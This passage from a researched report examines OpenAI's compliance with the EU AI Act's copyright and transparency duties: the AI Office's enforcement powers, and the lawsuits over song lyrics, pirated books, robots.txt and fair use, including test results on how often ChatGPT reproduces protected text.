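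The grades do not show whether a summary complies with the law. A lawful summary can lose points because the Lab counts optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers that fill them in. The researchers also chose the weights themselves. They assess documents, not training data, so a high grade would not prove that a provider had described its data truthfully.

On 7 August 2026, when AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries, its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had said which specific websites it crawled. The Lab also complained that OpenAI's summaries were hard to find because the company linked them from a general help page and not from its model documentation.

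The Lab has since found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that it believes still need one. Four are OpenAI's (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-OSS and Sora 2), fourteen are Google's and six are Anthropic's. The Lab calls this analysis preliminary. For example, if OpenAI built Sol from Luna, Luna's summary might cover both, unless the two differ enough to count as separate models. The Lab intends to treat such models as separate in future. GPT-5 is neither on the list of missing summaries nor among those the Lab has found.

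### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office could settle some of these questions. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information from providers, evaluate their models and require corrective measures. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It adopted detailed procedural rules for this on 20 July, according to the law firm Sorainen.

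The AI Office can therefore obtain the copyright policy that OpenAI has not published and ask for the missing domain names. It has told Parliament it will check whether summaries conform to the template. Under the Act's recitals, however, it should monitor these duties without assessing the training data work by work, so a novelist who wants to know whether OpenAI unlawfully copied a particular book would have to go to court.

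Providers have longer to bring older models into compliance, generally until 2 August 2027 for those placed on the market before 2 August 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This covers GPT-4, for example, but not GPT-5, which was released five days after the cut-off.

Before enforcement began, the AI Office worked with companies more informally. On 17 July 2026, it met the Code's signatories to discuss, among other things, transparency about web crawling and opt-outs, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

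### The requests of August 2026

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler describes earlier supervision as "very cooperative". The AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

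The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that it had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or answered its informal questions about copyright. Only about 26 companies had signed the Code by August 2025, so the recipients probably include some that never signed.

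The Commission did not name the companies, and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had been contacted. It is unclear from Virkkunen's description whether OpenAI was one of them, because OpenAI had published at least three summaries by then, but the Lab lists other OpenAI models without one. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had answered the informal questions.

If OpenAI received a request, that would not mean the Commission had found a violation. The requests come before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond.

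The Commission publicly acknowledges that it has since questioned OpenAI, but about security rather than copyright. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on that inquiry in October. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any copyright measure that named OpenAI.

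## What do the copyright lawsuits add?

Courts have examined OpenAI's use of copyrighted works more closely than any regulator has in public. The main lawsuits against the company provide evidence about the practices its commitments under the Code cover. They cannot establish that it broke those commitments, because they began before it signed the Code and concern older models and downloads. A German court has also applied European copyright law to OpenAI's models.

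| Case | Conduct at issue | Law | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | Song lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, released in 2023 and 2024 | German copyright law, which implements EU directives | OpenAI lost in November 2025; appeal pending |
| Authors v OpenAI | Book downloads from 2018; models released from 2020 to 2024 | US copyright law | Awaiting a ruling on fair use |
| The New York Times and other publishers v OpenAI | Copying of articles from 2019; models released from 2020 to 2024 | US copyright law | Awaiting a ruling on fair use |
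| Ziff Davis v OpenAI, robots.txt claim | Crawling before the lawsuit of April 2025 | US law on bypassing technical protections | Claim dismissed in December 2025 |
| Like Company v Google | Chatbot answers in 2023 and 2024 | EU copyright law | Advocate General's opinion, 2026 |

The American cases against OpenAI are all before one federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein.

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

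GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. They include "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA argued ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple queries. The parties disagreed over whether the models had memorised the lyrics. *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on them.

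A language model learns by guessing the next word of a text, comparing its guess with the real word and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. If a passage appears many times in the training data, these adjustments can make its exact wording the most likely continuation. OpenAI argued that its models learn from the training data as a whole and do not store particular texts.

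The Munich Regional Court disagreed on 11 November 2025. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it held that memorisation is itself a reproduction under copyright law. The court considered it irrelevant that a model stores lyrics as probability values rather than as a plain copy, because users can still retrieve them. It also held that ChatGPT makes another reproduction when it delivers the lyrics to a user.

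OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court accepted that the exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not training the model itself. The court reasoned that the exception allows copying for analysis, and that storing lyrics in a model serves no analytical purpose and interferes with the rightsholders' ability to exploit their work.

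On this reasoning, a songwriter whose lyrics a model has memorised can win without having opted out. OpenAI could therefore infringe copyright even if it obeyed every robots.txt file, as Measure 1.3 of the Code requires.

Finally, OpenAI argued that users are responsible for what they prompt ChatGPT to write. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and designed and run the models, and because simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics.

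The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI must also disclose how it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages that later proceedings will determine. GEMA lost only its claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Both sides had suggested asking the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the law, but the Munich court declined. The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

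In July 2026, the same regional court reached a similar conclusion about memorisation in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the work, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A British court had taken the opposite view of an image model in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

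Measure 1.4 requires precautions, not perfect results, so the GEMA ruling does not settle whether OpenAI's safeguards would satisfy it. But if simple queries were enough to produce the lyrics of nine famous songs, OpenAI's precautions had an obvious gap when it built those models.

### Safeguards against copied output

OpenAI describes its precautions in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against the authors in New York. Before training, it removes duplicate passages from its data, because repetition is a major cause of memorisation. It has done this since at least 2019 and later extended the method to near-duplicates and frequently quoted phrases. During training, it avoids reusing an excerpt until the model has gone through the whole dataset, and it uses mathematical techniques that favour general patterns over the details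 of individual examples. It then trains the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

The last safeguard is a filter on the model's answers. Checking every answer against trillions of words would take too long, so OpenAI used a Bloom filter, a compact index that can quickly show whether a sequence of words is probably on a list. OpenAI filled the list with passages that its own tests had shown the models were likely to reproduce, so a memorised passage that those tests missed would not be on it.

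Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter can prevent infringing answers, but only the precautions OpenAI takes before and during training address the infringement inside the model. Measure 1.4 concerns output, so a filter might be enough to satisfy the Code even though it would not satisfy the court.

Experts for both sides of the New York lawsuits tested how often OpenAI's models reproduce the works at issue. They searched real ChatGPT conversations and also tried to force the models to copy, often by giving them a passage and asking them to continue it. The results below are as OpenAI reports them in its brief against the authors and in a parallel brief against the news publishers, also titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

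| Who ran the test | What they examined | Copied text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, books | 20 million conversations | 14 passages, the longest 122 words |
| The authors | 108 million conversations | 31 passages |
| OpenAI's expert, news | 20 million conversations | 24 passages |
| The authors' expert | 5.3 million prompts designed to force copying | Copying in 0.53% of attempts; longest passage 1,899 words |
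| OpenAI's expert, news | 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles | On average, 2.3% of the content |
| Three news publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts designed to force copying | Partial copying of under 2.6% of their articles |

The searches of real conversations suggest that ChatGPT rarely reproduces the plaintiffs' works in ordinary use. But they covered only those works, about 200 books in the authors' case, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT copies protected text in general. Even at the low rate OpenAI's expert found for news, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copied passages.

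OpenAI stresses that the longest forced passage, 1,899 words from George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, was only about 0.6% of the novel. That comparison is reasonable for novels, but most song lyrics are shorter than that passage. Popular lyrics also appear on many websites, and OpenAI says this kind of repetition causes memorisation. The low rates in New York are therefore compatible with the Munich court's findings.

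The newest model in these tests is GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the tests provide no direct evidence about the models OpenAI has released since signing the Code. Ziff Davis, an American digital publisher, tried to add newer models, including GPT-5, to its case, but Stein put that part of the case on hold.

Output can also infringe copyright without copying word for word. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Stein let the authors' claims over ChatGPT's output go ahead after comparing two of its answers about Martin's books with the novels. He had earlier rejected a claim over news summaries that shared only facts and ideas with the original articles. Fiction is harder to summarise without using protected elements such as characters and plot. OpenAI's precautions mostly target verbatim or near-verbatim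 text, so they might not catch a detailed outline for a sequel. Measure 1.4 could cover such an outline if it infringes.

### Books from a pirate library

OpenAI acknowledges in its brief against the authors that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. It says it did not train any of the other models in the case on material downloaded from LibGen.

Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) gives more detail, although the public version is heavily redacted. The plaintiffs write that an OpenAI employee downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018, and that two others later obtained more through file-sharing software. OpenAI employees called the resulting datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2". In its research paper on GPT-3, the company called them "Books1" and "Books2", which the plaintiffs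 consider an attempt to conceal piracy.

The class plaintiffs claim that OpenAI deleted the LibGen files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns, and that it has never deleted any other training dataset. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. The deletion alone is weak evidence of a motive, because a company might delete pirated books either to stop breaking the law or to hide that it had broken it.

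OpenAI's main defence is that it downloaded the books only to train its models, so the court should judge the downloading and training as one use. The authors want the court to judge the downloading separately, as a way for OpenAI to avoid paying for books that were on sale. One California judge accepted Meta's argument that its downloads from LibGen were for training. Another objected to Anthropic keeping pirated books in a general library, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. OpenAI argues that it never built such a library.

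OpenAI's defence is harder to make under European law, because the exception for text and data mining covers only works the developer has lawful access to. In the Suno case, the Munich court found that Suno did not have lawful access to songs it had taken from YouTube by bypassing download restrictions.

The US Trade Representative listed LibGen as a notorious market in 2017, a year before the first download that the authors suing OpenAI describe. OpenAI now uses that list as a signal when it filters training data, so its current method should flag LibGen. However, the piracy commitment in Measure 1.2 applies to web crawling, and downloading a ready-made collection through file-sharing software is probably not crawling. If OpenAI downloaded LibGen that way today, it might break copyright law without breaking Measure 1.2, though the download would be hard to reconcile with the copyright policy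 that the Code and the AI Act require.

Even when OpenAI avoids LibGen, unlicensed books can still end up in its training data. The company writes that it trained later models on Common Crawl and other public websites, and that some or all of the authors' books, or parts of them, appear on those sites.

A dataset from a legitimate source can still raise problems. The news publishers say that OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies text for language research. The collection's licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A dispute over such a licence would fall outside the Code's commitments on crawling.

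### Is robots.txt a lock or a sign?

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, IGN and Mashable, alleges that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, copied pages that the company had disallowed in its robots.txt files. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had therefore violated Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

Stein dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. Stein (2025) wrote in *Opinion & Order* that a robots.txt file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. Ignoring the file also isn't circumvention, because a crawler doesn't need to break or unlock anything to do so. In a further *Opinion & Order* (2025), Stein refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about industry practice and changes to GPTBot.

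At that stage, Judge Stein had to assume that Ziff Davis's allegations were true, so he did not decide whether GPTBot had obeyed the robots.txt files. OpenAI won because the allegations did not amount to circumvention. The ruling concerned only Section 1201 and left the most important legal questions about robots.txt open, according to *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog. Ziff Davis's main copyright claims continued.

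A robots.txt file has more force in Europe, where it can serve as a valid opt-out and OpenAI has promised to follow it. If OpenAI's crawler ignored one today, OpenAI might not violate Section 1201, but it would breach Measure 1.3. Ziff Davis sued before OpenAI signed the Code, so the crawling described in its original complaint could not have breached that measure.

OpenAI itself gives considerable legal weight to a publisher's failure to use robots.txt. In its brief against the news publishers, it argues that they gave implied permission for ChatGPT to fetch their pages until they blocked ChatGPT-User, the program it used. OpenAI had announced the program in March 2023 and told publishers that it would honour robots.txt. *New York Times* employees discussed the announcement within days, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the program.

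That argument is consistent with OpenAI's position against Ziff Davis, since a notice can express a publisher's wishes without blocking access. But the argument depends on publishers being able to refuse. OpenAI dropped its promise about ChatGPT-User in December 2025, which makes it harder to treat a publisher's silence after that date as permission.

### Fair use in New York

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023. It and other publishers, including Ziff Davis, accuse the company of copying more than 10.8 million works. OpenAI replies that the publishers' own experts found that it used only 6.3 million of them in training. On 4 September 2026, both sides asked Judge Stein to decide central issues without a trial. The authors' case is at the same stage.

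OpenAI's defence is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. OpenAI argues that it used books and articles to learn language patterns and facts, and that this purpose is very different from that of the originals. It points out that the judges in the Meta and Anthropic cases both called training on books highly transformative.

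The parties disagree most sharply about harm to the market for the copyrighted works. OpenAI's economist found that ChatGPT had not reduced visits to the publishers' websites, and OpenAI notes that the *Times* has a record number of subscribers. The publishers respond that cheap AI-generated material will displace their work even when it copies nothing. They calculate that OpenAI's technology could produce a million short news-style articles for about $6,800. The writers suing OpenAI cite the judge in Meta's case, who wrote that training on copyrighted works "often will dramatically undermine the market for those works", although Meta won that case on what the judge considered limited evidence.

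The US government supports OpenAI, arguing in its filing that restricting language models through a mistaken view of fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress (United States, 2026). The news organisations opposed OpenAI's motion in October, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It thinks training is probably fair use, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers.

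Stein has narrowed the publishers' cases, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists further claims dismissed on 6 August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the court had not yet ruled on fair use on 2 November. Even a victory for the publishers might not settle whether ChatGPT's answers infringe. Their motion asks for judgment on output only against Microsoft, because the court must first resolve a request for sanctions against OpenAI.

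A fair use victory in the United States would not protect OpenAI in Europe, where copyright law has specific exceptions instead of a general fair use defence. European courts may also disagree with American courts about what counts as fair use. In the Suno case, the Munich court applied American law to training in the United States and found that it infringed copyright.

### Does the European exception cover training?

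The EU's Court of Justice could answer this question in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its chatbot's answers, including a summary of one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked whether such answers infringe a press publisher's rights, whether training a model counts as copying and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it.

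Advocate General Szpunar tentatively concludes that the exception covers copies made for training. His view is partly compatible with the Munich ruling, which accepts copying to assemble training data but rejects the exception for works that remain in the model. If the Court follows his advice and does not answer the questions about training, the appeal in the GEMA case could give it another chance to do so, because the Munich Higher Regional Court can refer its own questions.

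If the exception covers training broadly, whether OpenAI needs a rightsholder's permission would depend on whether that rightsholder has opted out. Otherwise, OpenAI would generally need permission even from rightsholders who never opted out, and obeying robots.txt would not be a defence.
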